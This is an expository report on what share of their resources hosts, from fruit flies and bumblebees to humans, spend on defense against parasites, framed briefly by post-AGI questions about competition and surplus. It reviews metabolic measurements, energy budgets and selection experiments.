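# How Much a Defended System Must Spend on Defense Against Parasites

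## The question and its terms

Parasites live by taking resources from another system, the host, at the host's expense. Nearly every living thing carries some, and hosts spend some of their resources on keeping parasites out, killing them and repairing the damage. Similarly, states pay for police, firms for locks and auditors, and the operators of AI systems for filters and monitoring. How large a share of its resources must a system spend on such defense? If its parasites keep improving, does that share grow until nothing is left for anything else?

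The question matters especially to people who think about the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people do. Such a world might be extremely rich. But if thieves, hostile software and expanding rivals never stop, a civilization that sets anything aside for non-instrumental ends (things it values for themselves, not for the power or security they bring) might lose ground to one that sets aside nothing. At a 2025 workshop, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether anyone can compete with "locusts", which the *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes as those who want to use all resources to replicate as fast as possible. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in a keynote that December, doubted that competition strips values away so thoroughly. The matter was still open in 2026, when the call for the *Upcoming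 Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* included the question of whether any equilibria "preserve non-competitive human values".

Most of the useful terms come from biology, where researchers have tried to measure what defense costs.

### What counts as a parasite

Biologists define "parasite" narrowly. Rózsa and Garay (2023), in *Definitions of parasitism, considering its potentially opposing effects at different levels*, compiled the textbook criteria, under which a parasite belongs to a different species from its host, lives in long-standing contact with the host's body and feeds on it. These criteria exclude mosquitoes, whose contact is too brief, cuckoos, which exploit a family rather than a body, and all people who exploit other people. This report covers cases from tapeworms to malware, so it needs a wider definition, in which a parasite is anything that lives by taking resources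 from a system at that system's expense. This includes worms, viruses, thieves, and cells that stop doing their job in the body and multiply on their own account. Rózsa and Garay point out that many people find the word offensive when it is used of humans, so it should describe the act of taking and not any class of people.

*A food web including parasites for kelp forests* follows a 2002 scheme by Lafferty and Kuris that sorts consumers by how many victims they use during one life stage and whether the victims have to die. A predator kills many victims, while a typical parasite uses one host and does not need it to die. The scheme also separates worms and similar parasites from pathogens such as viruses. Each worm is a separate infection and adds its own harm. A pathogen multiplies inside the host, so a single infection can cause the whole disease, as *Parasites in food webs* explains. A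 barrier that stops half the worms therefore prevents a good part of the harm, but one that stops half the virus particles may not prevent any. Pickpockets resemble worms in this respect, and self-copying malware resembles a virus.

A rival harms a system by getting first to resources they both need, without taking anything from the system's stores. Trees compete this way for light, and firms for customers. The remedy is to grow faster or use resources better, and immunity does not help. The same actor can become both a rival and a parasite. A state that merely outgrows its neighbor is a rival, but it becomes a parasite in the wide sense once it starts to levy tribute.

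*Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* (Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson, 2017) uses a thought experiment to give a general reason to expect parasites, even in a system that nobody has seen yet. It starts with a molecule that carries instructions for building a copying machine, together with a tag by which the machine recognizes what to copy. Sooner or later a copying error deletes some of the instructions and leaves the tag. The shortened molecule is a parasite, because the machine still copies it but it no longer helps to build machines. Copying it is also faster and uses fewer resources, since there is less to copy. Full protection would require a machine that checks the entire molecule before copying it. Checking uses resources and brings no benefit while there are no parasites, so variants that check less outcompete the strict ones, and then parasites can invade.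 By this argument, a system without parasites is unstable whether or not it has defenses.

The observations fit the argument. Virus particles outnumber cells by a factor of 10 to 100 in most environments, and the only organisms that seem to lack genetic parasites are some bacteria with very small genomes that themselves live as symbionts or parasites. The argument is less informative about how many resources defense must use. Koonin and colleagues derive a minimum from thermodynamics, since erasing information takes energy, but all known systems use many orders of magnitude more. Microbial genomes provide better evidence that the burden of defense matters, because they lose defense genes significantly more often than other genes. The argument also depends on competition among variants that arise by chance. It does not apply to a designed system whose owner maintains strict checks through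 years with few attacks, at least until a competitor that uses fewer resources appears.

### Share, burden and surplus

The defense share is the fraction of a system's budget that it spends on preventing, fighting and repairing what parasites do. The total burden adds the losses that parasites still cause. With a budget B, defense spending D and remaining losses L:

defense share = D / B

total burden = (D + L) / B

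Suppose a village harvests 100 sacks of grain, spends 6 of them on cats, sound granaries and repairs, and still loses 4 to rats. Its defense share is 6% and its total burden is 10%. If the villagers cut their spending to 2 sacks and the rats then took 15, the defense share would fall to 2% while the total burden rose to 17%. So a low defense share can mean either that adequate defense takes little grain or that the village has too little defense.

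The surplus is what remains after losses, ordinary running costs, defense, and whatever growth the system needs to keep rivals from displacing it. If the villagers of the first example eat 60 sacks and must put 20 into clearing land before their neighbors take it, they have 10 left for feasts, temples or anything else they value for its own sake.

None of these fractions means much unless the budget is specified. *How to Live with the Enemy* (Råberg, 2014) describes a study of wild field voles in which adult males with more fleas, ticks and tapeworms were in better bodily condition than males with fewer. The males that kept up their condition under a heavier load also invested less in reproduction, so measuring condition alone would miss that loss. Similarly, a firm's security budget may look small while its engineers lose hours every week to security procedures.

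### What an estimator has to count

Some of the cost falls due when nothing is attacking. This is the standing cost, which *Comparing constitutive and induced costs of symbiont-conferred resistance to parasitoids in aphids* defines as the cost of having the ability to resist, whether or not a parasite ever arrives. The response cost is the extra cost of fighting an actual attack. If the standing cost is s, the response cost is r and a system is under attack for a fraction p of the time, it pays on average

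s + p × r

When attacks are rare, p is small and nearly all of the host's spending on defense is standing cost. A host that responded only when attacked would spend less, but it would have no protection until the response began. *Coevolutionary feedback elevates constitutive immune defence* puts this delay at several hours to several days.

Standing costs are also easier to miss than response costs. An experimenter can provoke an immune response with a harmless foreign substance and watch what changes, but cannot trigger a defense that is always on. Cressler, Graham and Day (2015), in *Evolution of hosts paying manifold costs of defence*, observe that empirical studies often fail to detect standing costs and find response costs more frequently. A possible reason comes from their mathematical model, in which hosts evolved under one kind of cost or the other. The hosts' rate of recovery from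 infection shifted more when response costs changed than when standing costs did. If the model is right, the effects of variation in standing costs are harder to detect in nature, so failing to find these costs is weak evidence that they are absent.

A defense can also damage its owner. When the bacterium *Chlamydia trachomatis* infects the reproductive tract, the immune response often scars the fallopian tubes and leaves the patient infertile, with few other effects on health. Preventing such damage also takes resources. Rauw (2012) reports in *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* that the body destroys an estimated 95% of its maturing T cells, a class of immune cell, partly to remove those that would attack the body itself. In the model of Cressler and colleagues, if self-damage grows with the speed of recovery, hosts can evolve slower recovery, even to the point of chronic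 infection, because recovering faster would harm them more than the parasite does. Outside biology, the nearest equivalent is the false alarm, such as a fraud filter that freezes an honest customer's account.

Defense can also limit what a system can be or let in. Bacteria pick up useful genes from one another, and lineages that stop doing so accumulate harmful mutations. Defenses against foreign DNA block useful genes along with parasitic ones, and Koonin and colleagues think this may be the main drawback of defense in microbes. Measuring only the energy spent on defense would miss this loss. Similarly, a company that bars all outside software goes without useful tools.

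The last item on the list is the losses that parasites still cause. Self-damage and lost openness are hard to count because they shrink the budget without being recorded as spending. A defense share computed from spending alone is therefore a lower bound on what the system gives up for defense.

### Resistance and tolerance

Hosts have two ways to reduce their losses. Resistance keeps parasites out or kills them. Tolerance limits the harm they do without reducing their number. If health declines in a straight line as parasites increase, the loss is simply

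loss = n × t

where n is the number of parasites in the host and t is the harm that each one does. Resistance lowers n. Tolerance lowers t, and Råberg accordingly measures it as the slope of the line that relates a host's health or fitness to its parasite load: the shallower the slope, the more tolerant the host.

Two inherited blood conditions illustrate the difference in people. The sickle-cell gene is a resistance factor because it reduces the density of malaria parasites in the blood. Alpha-thalassaemia does not change the density, but its carriers suffer less life-threatening malaria, and *Animal Defenses against Infectious Agents* classes it as very likely a case of tolerance. The difference is starker in monkeys infected with simian immunodeficiency virus, a relative of HIV. The virus reaches high levels in both sooty mangabeys, its natural hosts, and macaques, which are not natural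 hosts, but the mangabeys stay healthy while the macaques develop AIDS.

Tolerance complicates any estimate of the resources a host uses for defense. A tolerant host can look undefended because it is full of parasites and shows no sign of fighting them, yet it may be using a lot of resources to repair tissue. Rauw notes that researchers find this repair hard to separate from the ordinary upkeep of cells. Parasites should also become more common in the whole population when hosts evolve tolerance, whereas they should become rarer when hosts evolve resistance.

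### Three questions in one

The question of how much a defended system must spend on defense has three parts: how large the defense share is, whether that share has a ceiling no matter how much attackers improve, and whether the system is free to use whatever remains.

Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. A share that starts at 5% and doubles each time attackers improve will take up the whole budget within five rounds, while a share that starts at 30% and never passes 40% always leaves at least 60% of the budget for other uses. Even if the share has a ceiling, spending can grow forever, provided the budget grows as fast. Since no share can exceed 100%, a ceiling is only interesting if it leaves room for upkeep and growth.

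A low share does not guarantee a surplus, as an example from animal evolution shows. In natural selection, heritable variants that leave more descendants become more common. Fitness is a variant's expected contribution to future generations, relative to the alternatives. It depends on how quickly the variant reproduces as well as on how many offspring it leaves. Rózsa and Garay imagine an infection that halves both lifespan and fertility, so that a host lives one year and leaves two offspring instead of living two years and leaving four. Starting from a single animal, both the infected and healthy lines number 16 after four years, so the infection harms every host without slowing the lineage's growth.

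Life-history theory studies how selection divides an organism's limited resources among growth, reproduction and upkeep. Immunity traditionally counts as upkeep, though some recent work, such as *Experimental evidence of life history trade-offs during ultra-endurance physical activity*, lists defense separately. An organism cannot use the same resources for two functions, and biologists call the resulting loss a trade-off. Rauw remarks that without trade-offs, the evolutionary ideal would be a creature that matures at birth, reproduces continuously and never dies.

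Suppose an animal spends 2% of its energy on immunity and has some left over that aids neither survival nor reproduction. A mutant that turns a little of this idle energy into offspring leaves more descendants, and in time they replace the rest of the population. The process repeats until no idle energy remains. Rauw cites a theory of Beilharz and colleagues that when the environment supplies more resources, organisms use them to raise fitness until it can improve no further. If the animal's parasites vanished and the 2% became available, its descendants would eventually put that into reproduction as well, so they would have no surplus even though they spent nothing on defense.

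The argument depends on continued selection for reproduction. Selection for a different trait directs resources to that trait instead. Farmers have bred broiler chickens, pigs and dairy cattle for high production, and Rauw reports that the gains often came with behavioral, physiological and immunological problems. These animals had no surplus resources either, so some of the resources for the extra meat and milk came from their defenses.

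## Measuring what an immune system costs to run

The immune system is the obvious place to measure what share of the body's resources goes to defense. Researchers can estimate the immune system's weight and record how much more oxygen an animal uses during an immune response. The energy the immune system uses when it has nothing to fight is much harder to measure, and is probably most of what it uses in a healthy person.

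### The weight of the cells

A healthy man of 73 kg has about 1.8 trillion immune cells with a combined weight of about 1.2 kg, according to Sender, Weiss and colleagues (2023), in *The total mass, number, and distribution of immune cells*. This is 1.6% of his body mass. Nobody can count so many cells directly. Researchers count them in thin slices of tissue, work out a density and multiply it by the weight of the organ. If a slice of thickness T shows n cells of diameter D in an area A, the density is

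cells per cm³ = n / (A × (T + D))

The calculation includes the diameter because a cell shows up in the slice even when only its edge lies inside. Sender and colleagues combined published densities of this kind with newer images of the spleen, lymph nodes and similar organs, with many cell types labeled at once. They checked their estimates using chemical marks on DNA that differ between cell types.

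The methods agreed well where they overlapped, although published densities for the same cell type in the same tissue sometimes differed tenfold. The total weight also depends heavily on macrophages, the large cells that swallow microbes and debris. Macrophages make up 10% of immune cells but nearly half of the total mass of immune cells, and their size varies from tissue to tissue.

Weight is a poor guide to how much energy the immune system uses. The 1.2 kg figure leaves out the skin, the mucus and the defensive proteins that the liver releases into the blood. Some tissues also use many times more energy per gram than others, so 1.6% of the body's mass could use a much larger share of its energy.

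### The energy use of an idle immune system

Physiologists usually measure energy use through oxygen consumption. They place a resting, fasting animal in a chamber, or a person's head under a clear hood, and record how much oxygen disappears from the air. This gives the resting metabolic rate, roughly the energy the body needs to keep itself going. (Basal and standard metabolic rate are stricter versions of the same measurement.) Resting metabolism accounts for 60 to 75% of the energy people use, according to Gurven, Trumble and colleagues in *High resting metabolic rate among Amazonian forager-horticulturalists experiencing high pathogen burden* (2016).

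An oxygen reading covers the whole body, and nobody can switch off a person's immune system to measure its share. Norman, Cortese and colleagues (2026), in *The myth of the metabolic baseline*, write that no estimate of this standing energy use is available. They suggest 7 to 8% of the standard metabolic rate as biologically plausible and use 7% in their own energy budget for a mammal, where they class the figure as speculative. The budget may also count some energy twice, because it has separate lines for making proteins and for pumping ions across cell membranes, and immune cells do both. Norman and colleagues leave out a line for the liver's work for this reason, but they keep one for immunity.

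Straub (2014), in *Insulin resistance, selfish brain, and selfish immune system*, gives a much higher figure. In Straub's table of organs, a quiescent immune system uses 1,600 kJ a day, or 16% of the roughly 10,000 kJ used by a person of 80 kg and 1.80 m. Straub describes the 10,000 kJ once as the energy use of a sedentary person and once as the basal rate. It fits a sedentary day better, because a standard prediction equation gives a 30-year-old man of that size a basal rate of about 7,500 kJ. The 1,600 kJ would then be about 21% of resting energy use.

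The table also counts some energy twice. Its entries add up to 11,600 kJ, or exactly 10,000 kJ without the 1,600 kJ for the immune system, so the entries for other organs must already include the energy used by immune cells. Straub notes that the figures for the liver, gut, spleen, lungs and skin include immune cells, and these five total 3,200 kJ. If they include most of the 1,600 kJ, immune cells use about half the energy of all five organs, which seems a lot for organs that also digest food, process nutrients and keep the lungs moving.

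The estimate can also be checked against the weight of the immune cells. Spread over a day, 1,600 kJ is 18.5 watts, or about 15 watts per kilogram for 1.2 kg of cells. The whole-body average, based on Straub's own total, is under 1.5 watts per kilogram. Immune cells would therefore use energy about ten times as fast as the average tissue and nearly as fast as the brain, which uses about 20 watts per kilogram, based on Straub's figure for the central nervous system and a brain weight of 1.4 kg. The comparison is a little unfair because the immune system also requires energy outside its own cells, for example to make defensive proteins in the liver. Even so, 15 watts per kilogram looks high for cells at rest.

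The estimate of 7% implies about 5 watts per kilogram. Per cell, the two estimates come to roughly 3 and 10 picowatts (trillionths of a watt). Measuring the heat that isolated white blood cells give off could help decide between them. The measurements would have to include macrophages, because they make up so much of the mass.

The true figure could also be lower than 7%. Immune cells make up 1.6% of the body's weight, so they would use 1.6% of its energy if they used energy at the same rate as the rest of the body. Rauw cites a study of wild white-footed mice that found that maintaining the immune system took minimal energy, while mounting a response took a significant amount. Rauw also reports that about 98% of many-celled species have only innate immunity, the general-purpose defenses that work without learning to recognize a particular microbe. Maintaining innate immunity probably takes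 little energy, because it involves little tissue and its cells turn over slowly. So even a good figure for people would not apply to most animals.

For people, 7 to 8% of resting energy seems the best available guess, with Straub's figure as a high alternative.

### What a response adds

Researchers have measured how much energy an immune response uses in many species. Cabrera-Martínez, Herrera and Cruz-Neto (2018), in *The energetic cost of mounting an immune response for Pallas's long-tongued bat*, caught 13 nectar-feeding bats in Mexico and measured each one's oxygen use for two hours. They then injected seven with lipopolysaccharide, a bacterial toxin that sets off an immune response without infecting the animal, and the other six with salt solution. An hour later, the resting rate of oxygen use had risen by 63% in the bats given the toxin and by 15% in those given salt solution. After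 four hours the two groups no longer differed.

The whole response used 0.73 kJ, about as much as a resting bat uses in two hours. This was only 2% of the bat's daily energy use, which Cabrera-Martínez and colleagues estimated from its weight. They calculate that the bat could recover the energy by visiting three or four flowers beyond the 183 it already needs. The share therefore depends on the comparison, since the same response is 63% of one energy budget but 2% of another. The rise in the first hour also depends on the dose, which the researchers chose after lower doses produced no measurable response in pilot tests.

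The table below compares this result with others. The figures for the tits, sparrows and butterflies come from Rauw. Those for the other insects, the trout and the tuco-tucos (burrowing rodents) come from Bonneaud, Wilson and Seebacher (2016), *Immune-Challenged Fish Up-Regulate Their Metabolic Scope to Support Locomotion*. The human figures come from Parker, Sadhir and colleagues (2023), *Effect of influenza vaccination on resting metabolic rate and c-reactive protein concentrations*, who ran the vaccination study themselves and cite earlier work for the rest.

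| Host | Challenge | Measurement | Rise in energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| White cabbage butterfly pupae | Nylon implant | Standard rate, against control pupae | 8% |
| Four other insect species | Foreign object that blood cells wrap up | Metabolic rate after the challenge | Up to 28% |
| Rainbow trout | Vaccine | Routine rate, against unvaccinated fish | About 20% |
| Great tits | Injected sheep red blood cells | Basal rate of males | 9% |
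| Marsh tit nestlings | Fleas | Resting rate at night, against control nestlings | 17% |
| House sparrows | Injected plant protein that activates T cells | Resting rate | 29% |
| Tuco-tucos | Injected sheep red blood cells | Metabolic rate | 20–35% (15% of a day's energy) |
| Pallas's long-tongued bats | Injected bacterial toxin | Resting rate, same animals before and after | 63% (2% of a day's energy) |
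| Fish-eating bats | Injected bacterial toxin | Resting rate after injection | 185% (12–15% of a day's energy) |
| Male students | Mild respiratory infection | Resting rate while ill | 8% |
| Young adults | Influenza vaccine | Resting rate, same people before and after | None detected |
| Patients | Sepsis | Resting rate | 30% |

The table is little help in judging which species' immune system takes more resources to run. House sparrows injected with the bacterial toxin showed no rise in one set of measurements, a rise of 10 to 14% in another and up to 40% in others. In the experiments that Cabrera-Martínez and colleagues compare, the dose per kilogram varied fiftyfold, researchers took readings at different times after the injection, and some reported a peak while others reported an average.

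The vaccination study shows how small a human immune response can be. Parker and colleagues measured resting energy use and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation in the blood, in 17 young adults before an influenza vaccination and again two and seven days after it. By the second day, the concentration of C-reactive protein had roughly doubled, whereas in severe inflammation it can rise a thousandfold. Resting energy use did not change significantly. Because it varies from day to day, Parker and colleagues treat 6% as the smallest meaningful change, so the study could have missed an increase of a few percent. The participants had all had influenza vaccines before, which probably made the response easier.

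Fever accounts for much of the extra energy the body uses in a real illness. According to Rauw, each degree Celsius of fever raises energy use by 7 to 15%, depending on the species. A two-degree fever would add 14 to 30%, well above the students' 8%.

Straub and Schradin (2016), in *Chronic inflammatory systemic diseases*, report energy needs of about 15,000 kJ a day in sepsis and up to 20,000 kJ in patients with extensive burns, as much as soldiers use in jungle training. They attribute these figures to the immune and repair systems, but the comparison with soldiers only makes sense if they are totals for the whole body. The totals are 50% and 100% above the 10,000 kJ used in a sedentary day. Severely ill people also lose their appetite and live on their reserves. Straub and Schradin estimate that these last about 43 days in a modern woman and lasted about 19 in a female of *Australopithecus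 afarensis*, an early relative of humans, so a response on this scale has to end within weeks.

### Costs that an oxygen reading misses

A rise in oxygen use is a net figure, so it may be close to zero if the body fuels an immune response by slowing down something else. Parker and colleagues cite an experiment in which a mild immune challenge left the metabolic rate of mice unchanged while their digestive and reproductive systems received less energy. In the students with respiratory infections, testosterone fell by 10% while resting energy use rose by 8%. Sick animals and people also move less, so their daily energy use can stay level or fall while the immune system uses more.

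Bonneaud and colleagues injected some mosquitofish with bacterial toxin and others with sheep red blood cells. Only the toxin raised resting oxygen use, but both groups gained less weight over the following week than control fish did. The response to sheep cells seems to have used resources that did not show up in the oxygen reading. Another explanation is that the researchers measured oxygen use too early, on day seven. In other fish species, the production of antibodies against sheep cells peaks between days ten and twelve.

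Hidden costs are even harder to measure in wild animals. *Costs and constraints of cellular immune activity during development* (2025) reports that young blue monkeys with higher levels of an immune marker in their urine rested more. But monkeys in better condition also had higher levels of the marker, so comparing monkeys with high and low immune activity mixes up the costs of immunity with differences in the resources each monkey has available for it.

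The clearest human evidence comes from the Shuar, who live by farming, hunting and fishing in the Ecuadorian Amazon and have persistently active immune systems. In *Constraint and trade-offs regulate energy expenditure during childhood*, Urlacher, Snodgrass and colleagues (2019) measured the resting energy use of 44 Shuar children, and their total energy use over about eleven days. To measure total energy use, they used doubly labeled water, which contains rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The rates at which these leave the body show how much carbon dioxide the body produces, and so how much energy it uses. They compared the results with data on 40 children from the United States and the United Kingdom.

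After adjustment for age, sex and body composition, the Shuar children used 1,255 kcal a day at rest, 20% more than the 1,042 kcal the other children used. Their total energy use was 1,738 kcal a day, against 1,811 for the other children, a difference within the margin of error. A researcher who measured only the total would therefore have concluded that heavy infection takes no extra energy. Resting functions took up 72% of the Shuar children's energy and 58% of the other children's.

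It is less certain that immunity accounts for the entire 213 kcal. Among the Shuar, children with more antibodies in their blood used more energy at rest, which supports Urlacher and colleagues' explanation. But the comparison children came from two older studies, and the American ones had eaten before their measurements, so the researchers had to convert those readings. If the whole difference were due to immunity, the Shuar children's immune systems would use 12% of their total energy on top of what the other children's immune systems use.

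Results from adults fit the idea of a fixed total less well. Gurven and colleagues measured 1,300 adults among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon and about 70% of whom carry parasitic worms at any given time. Resting metabolic rates were 18 to 47% higher than expected in women and 22 to 40% higher in men, depending on which of six standard equations was used. High white blood cell counts and worm infections together accounted for an excess of 10 to 15%. Total energy use was also elevated in a subset of 40 adults. The Tsimane are very active, which may explain the higher total, but these data don't show that their bodies fully offset the extra energy used because of infection.

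The 10 to 15% figure is also a correlation in data collected under difficult conditions. Three quarters of the participants had eaten within the previous five hours, and digestion raises energy use. Gurven and colleagues corrected statistically for recent meals, time of day and weather. The estimate is still more credible than the 18 to 47%, which includes the effect of every difference between the Tsimane and the people on whom the equations are based.

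*Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis*, a 2026 simulation study, assumes that total energy use in hunter-gatherer families stays about the same however active the immune system is, after accounting for age, sex and body mass. If this is right, daily totals cannot show how much energy immune defense uses, and researchers have to measure how much energy other bodily functions lose to it.

Measuring people only while they are awake, as Parker and colleagues did, adds another error. Norman and colleagues estimate that 60% of the energy for immune upkeep is used during non-REM sleep, which is largely dreamless, and only 25% during waking hours. In their budget, immunity takes about 11% of the resting energy used during non-REM sleep but only 4% of that used while awake. These splits are rough inferences, mostly from human and other mammalian data. If immunity does take 4% of waking energy,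 it would have to use two and a half times its normal amount to raise the total by 6%, so a vaccine could have doubled the energy use of the participants' immune systems without producing a change that the researchers would have counted as meaningful.

### A yearly average for one person

These figures can now go into the formula s + p × r. Take 7% of resting energy as the standing cost and 8% as the response cost of a mild infection, and assume 20 days of illness a year:

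7% + (20 / 365) × 8% = 7.4%

The number of sick days is an assumption, but changing it has little effect on the average. Another week with a two-degree fever, at 11% per degree, raises the average to 7.9%. A person would need about 320 days of mild illness a year before the responses used as much energy as the standing immune system. If the body offset two thirds of the energy used in a response by cutting other functions, a mild infection would really use 24%, and the 20 days would add 1.3 percentage points instead of 0.4.

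The choice of standing cost changes the result much more:

| Assumptions | Standing cost | Response cost, yearly average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune cells use energy at the body's average rate; 20 days of mild illness | 1.6% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Norman and colleagues' figure; 20 days of mild illness | 7% | 0.4% | 7.4% |
| Straub's figure; 20 days of mild illness | 21% | 0.4% | About 22% |
| Norman and colleagues' figure; infection all year, at the Tsimane excess | 7% | 10–15% | 17–22% |

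All these are percentages of the energy a person would use at rest without any illness. Constant infection raises the energy used at rest, so the 17 to 22% in the last row is 15 to 19% of what such a person actually uses. That row also assumes that the Tsimane have the same standing cost as everyone else, which may be wrong if frequent childhood infections lead to a larger immune system.

The percentage also depends on whether it is measured against resting or total energy use. Resting energy is 60 to 75% of the total, so 7.4% of resting energy is about 5% of all the energy a person uses. The definition of defense can change the figure even more. Wells and Stock (2020), in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, count only responses to actual threats and repair of the damage as defense. They class routine upkeep of the immune system as maintenance, like the upkeep of any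 other organ. By their definition, the person in the second row spends 0.4% of resting energy on defense.

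## Measuring what defense costs in growth and offspring

Natural selection acts on fitness, and energy affects fitness only through what an organism can do with it. A well-fed animal may lose nothing by using an extra 5% of its energy, because it can eat a little more, while a starving one may die sooner. Similarly, a person whose immune system uses 5% of their energy would not necessarily have 5% more children without it. Energy use is therefore only a proxy for the fitness lost to defense, and to measure that loss biologists have to find out how much growth, survival or reproduction the host gives up.

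Resources other than energy can also run short. Wells and Stock note that life-history theory could include several, such as particular nutrients, but that in practice researchers prioritize energy and time. Protein may matter more for immunity. Rauw reports that caterpillars infected with a virus and sheep infected with intestinal worms chose food richer in protein than healthy ones did. If protein limits these animals, an immune response that barely raises their oxygen use could still slow their growth.

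Good health is also not a reliable measure of fitness. When people took up farming, signs of ill health became more common, yet populations grew because women had children at shorter intervals. Wells and Stock suggest that early farmers put more energy into defense and reproduction, and less into growth and upkeep.

The fitness cost of a defense is the fraction of fitness that a host loses by having it:

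fitness cost = 1 − W₁ / W₀

Here W₁ is the fitness of hosts with the defense and W₀ the fitness of otherwise identical hosts without it. If resistant flies leave 90 descendants for every 100 that susceptible flies leave, the cost is 10%. In a place without parasites, this is a standing cost. Most experiments measure only one part of fitness, such as the number of eggs a female lays in three days, and a host can sometimes make up a loss in one part with a gain in another.

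### Triggering immunity without an infection

A sick animal may lose offspring because of the parasite or because of its own immune response. To separate the two, researchers use harmless injections like those in the oxygen experiments.

Moret and Schmid-Hempel (2000), in *Survival for Immunity*, did this with 300 worker bumblebees from nine colonies. They injected the bees with lipopolysaccharide (the bacterial toxin also used on the bats), with sterile latex beads about the size of bacteria, with both, or with salt solution alone. The bees then had sugar water for an hour and nothing after that. Bees injected with salt solution alone lived for 20.8 hours on average. Compared with that group, the death rate at any given moment was 1.56 times as high in bees injected with beads and about 1.75 times as high in bees injected with the toxin. Worker bumblebees rarely lay eggs and serve their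 colony by staying alive to work, so dying earlier reduces their fitness.

In a separate test, bees with unlimited sugar water survived equally well over three days whether or not they had received the toxin or the beads, even at ten times the dose of toxin and a hundred times the dose of beads. So the injections reduced survival only when the bees could not replace what they used, and were not poisonous in themselves.

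The abstract describes the result as a 50 to 70% reduction in survival, which is easy to misread because the figures compare death rates, not lifespans. Starving bees run out of fuel at similar times, so even a much higher death rate shortens their lives only slightly. The published margin of error implies that the control bees' lifespans had a standard deviation of about five hours. If times of death follow a Weibull curve, a standard formula for times to failure, a death rate 1.56 to 1.75 times as high shortens life by about 10%, or two hours.

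Fed bees probably escape the cost by eating more. *An immune response in the bumblebee, Bombus terrestris leads to increased food consumption* found that immune-stimulated bees drank more honey water than control bees without being more active. Some costs may remain even when food is plentiful. *Immune response impairs learning in free-flying bumble-bees* found impaired learning in colonies with unlimited food, a cost that counting energy or eggs would not measure directly.

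The injection itself can also distort the comparison. In *Immune responses of honeybees and their fitness costs as compared to bumblebees*, honeybees injected with salt solution alone survived less well than untouched ones, perhaps partly because healthy nestmates rejected them. If the needle wound itself triggers an immune response that reduces fitness, comparing against salt-injected animals underestimates the fitness cost of immunity.

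How far do such results hold for other species? A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically, gives a partial answer. Foo, Lagisz and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of immune challenges on the mean and variance in reproductive investment*, collected 96 papers on 54 species, from crustaceans to mammals. They left out live infections, laboratory strains and domesticated animals. For each result they calculated

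log ratio = ln(mean of challenged animals / mean of controls)

so a negative number means that challenged animals invested less in reproduction. The average was −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.01. This is a reduction of about 5%, and the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 9% to an increase of 1%.

That average covers courtship, sperm counts and the feeding of young as well as eggs. For reproductive output alone, mainly the number and size of eggs and offspring, the log ratio was −0.097, a reduction of about 9%, with an interval from 3 to 15%. The probability of so large an effect arising by chance was 0.007. Multiplying by five to allow for the five categories gives 0.035, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

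Foo and colleagues set out to test whether a threatened animal breeds more. An animal that is likely to die soon gains little by saving resources for later, so it may do better to put everything into its current offspring, a response called terminal investment. In one experiment, house sparrows vaccinated against a virus were more likely than others to lay a replacement clutch, and their nestlings were heavier. Old animals in the meta-analysis increased their investment by 18% on average, but there were few results for them and the interval included zero. If some animals respond to a threat by breeding more and others by breeding less, an average near zero can hide large changes in both directions. The results varied widely, and sampling error explained only about 3% of the variation.

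These experiments measure only the response cost, and they may overstate the lifetime loss because an animal that lays fewer eggs this month may be saving resources for the next brood.

### Breeding for resistance

Selective breeding can reveal part of the standing cost. Researchers breed hosts for resistance over several generations, then compare them with unselected hosts, keeping both groups free of parasites.

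The best-known experiments use fruit flies and parasitoid wasps. A parasitoid wasp lays its egg inside a fly larva, and the young wasp eats the larva from within. Some larvae survive by surrounding the egg with blood cells, which form a dark capsule that is still visible in the adult fly. *Natural and Artificial Selection for Parasitoid Resistance in Drosophila melanogaster Leave Different Genetic Signatures* describes selecting for this ability by exposing larvae to wasps for 24 hours and breeding only from the adults that emerge with a capsule. Resistance in those lines rose from 20% to 50% in five generations.

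Kraaijeveld and Godfray (1997), in *Trade-off between parasitoid resistance and larval competitive ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, found that larvae from resistant lines competed less well for food even when no wasp had attacked them. Fellowes, Kraaijeveld and Godfray (1998), in *Trade-off associated with selection for increased ability to resist parasitoid attack*, found a similar result with another wasp species. In the second study, five generations of selection raised the proportion of larvae that survived an attack from about 0.5% to between 40 and 50%. Without wasps, the resistant larvae survived less well than controls when competition was moderate to severe.

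*Basis of the trade-off between parasitoid resistance and larval competitive ability* reports that resistant larvae had about twice as many blood cells for a given volume of blood. They also ate more slowly, as Fellowes, Kraaijeveld and Godfray (1999), in *Association between feeding rate and parasitoid resistance in Drosophila melanogaster*, found in lines selected for resistance to either wasp. These differences probably explain the cost of resistance, since slow eaters do well enough when food is plentiful but get less of it in a crowd.

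A later experiment varied the food supply directly. *Parallel and costly changes to cellular immunity* (2017) raised larvae from selected or control lines of three fruit fly species together with larvae from a standard white-eyed strain. With plenty of food, the selected lines did as well as the controls in all three species. With a tenth of the food, their survival was less than half that of the controls in two species and about a third in the other.

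The size of this loss depends partly on the competitors. A larva that eats slowly loses food to faster neighbors, but if all the larvae in a bottle ate equally slowly, the food might support nearly as many of them as if they all ate quickly. So even if resistance halves a larva's chance of surviving competition, it doesn't necessarily use half of the population's resources.

Other selection experiments have had similar results. Rauw describes one in which flies selected for resistance to a fungus for 15 generations had lower fitness than control flies when the fungus was absent. In sheep, the genotypes most susceptible to scrapie, a fatal brain disease, are associated with better survival after birth when there is no scrapie.

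Some resistance reduces growth even though it uses little or no extra energy. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* can become resistant to the virus T4 through a mutation that changes the surface molecules to which the virus attaches. In competition experiments that Richard Lenski published in 1988, resistant mutants generally grew less well than their susceptible ancestor, though the size of the disadvantage varied among mutants. Lenski also found that resistant bacteria could evolve to lose some of this disadvantage while remaining resistant. The disadvantage measured soon after a defense appears may therefore be larger than it is in the long run. Flies selected for only five generations have had little time for such adjustments.

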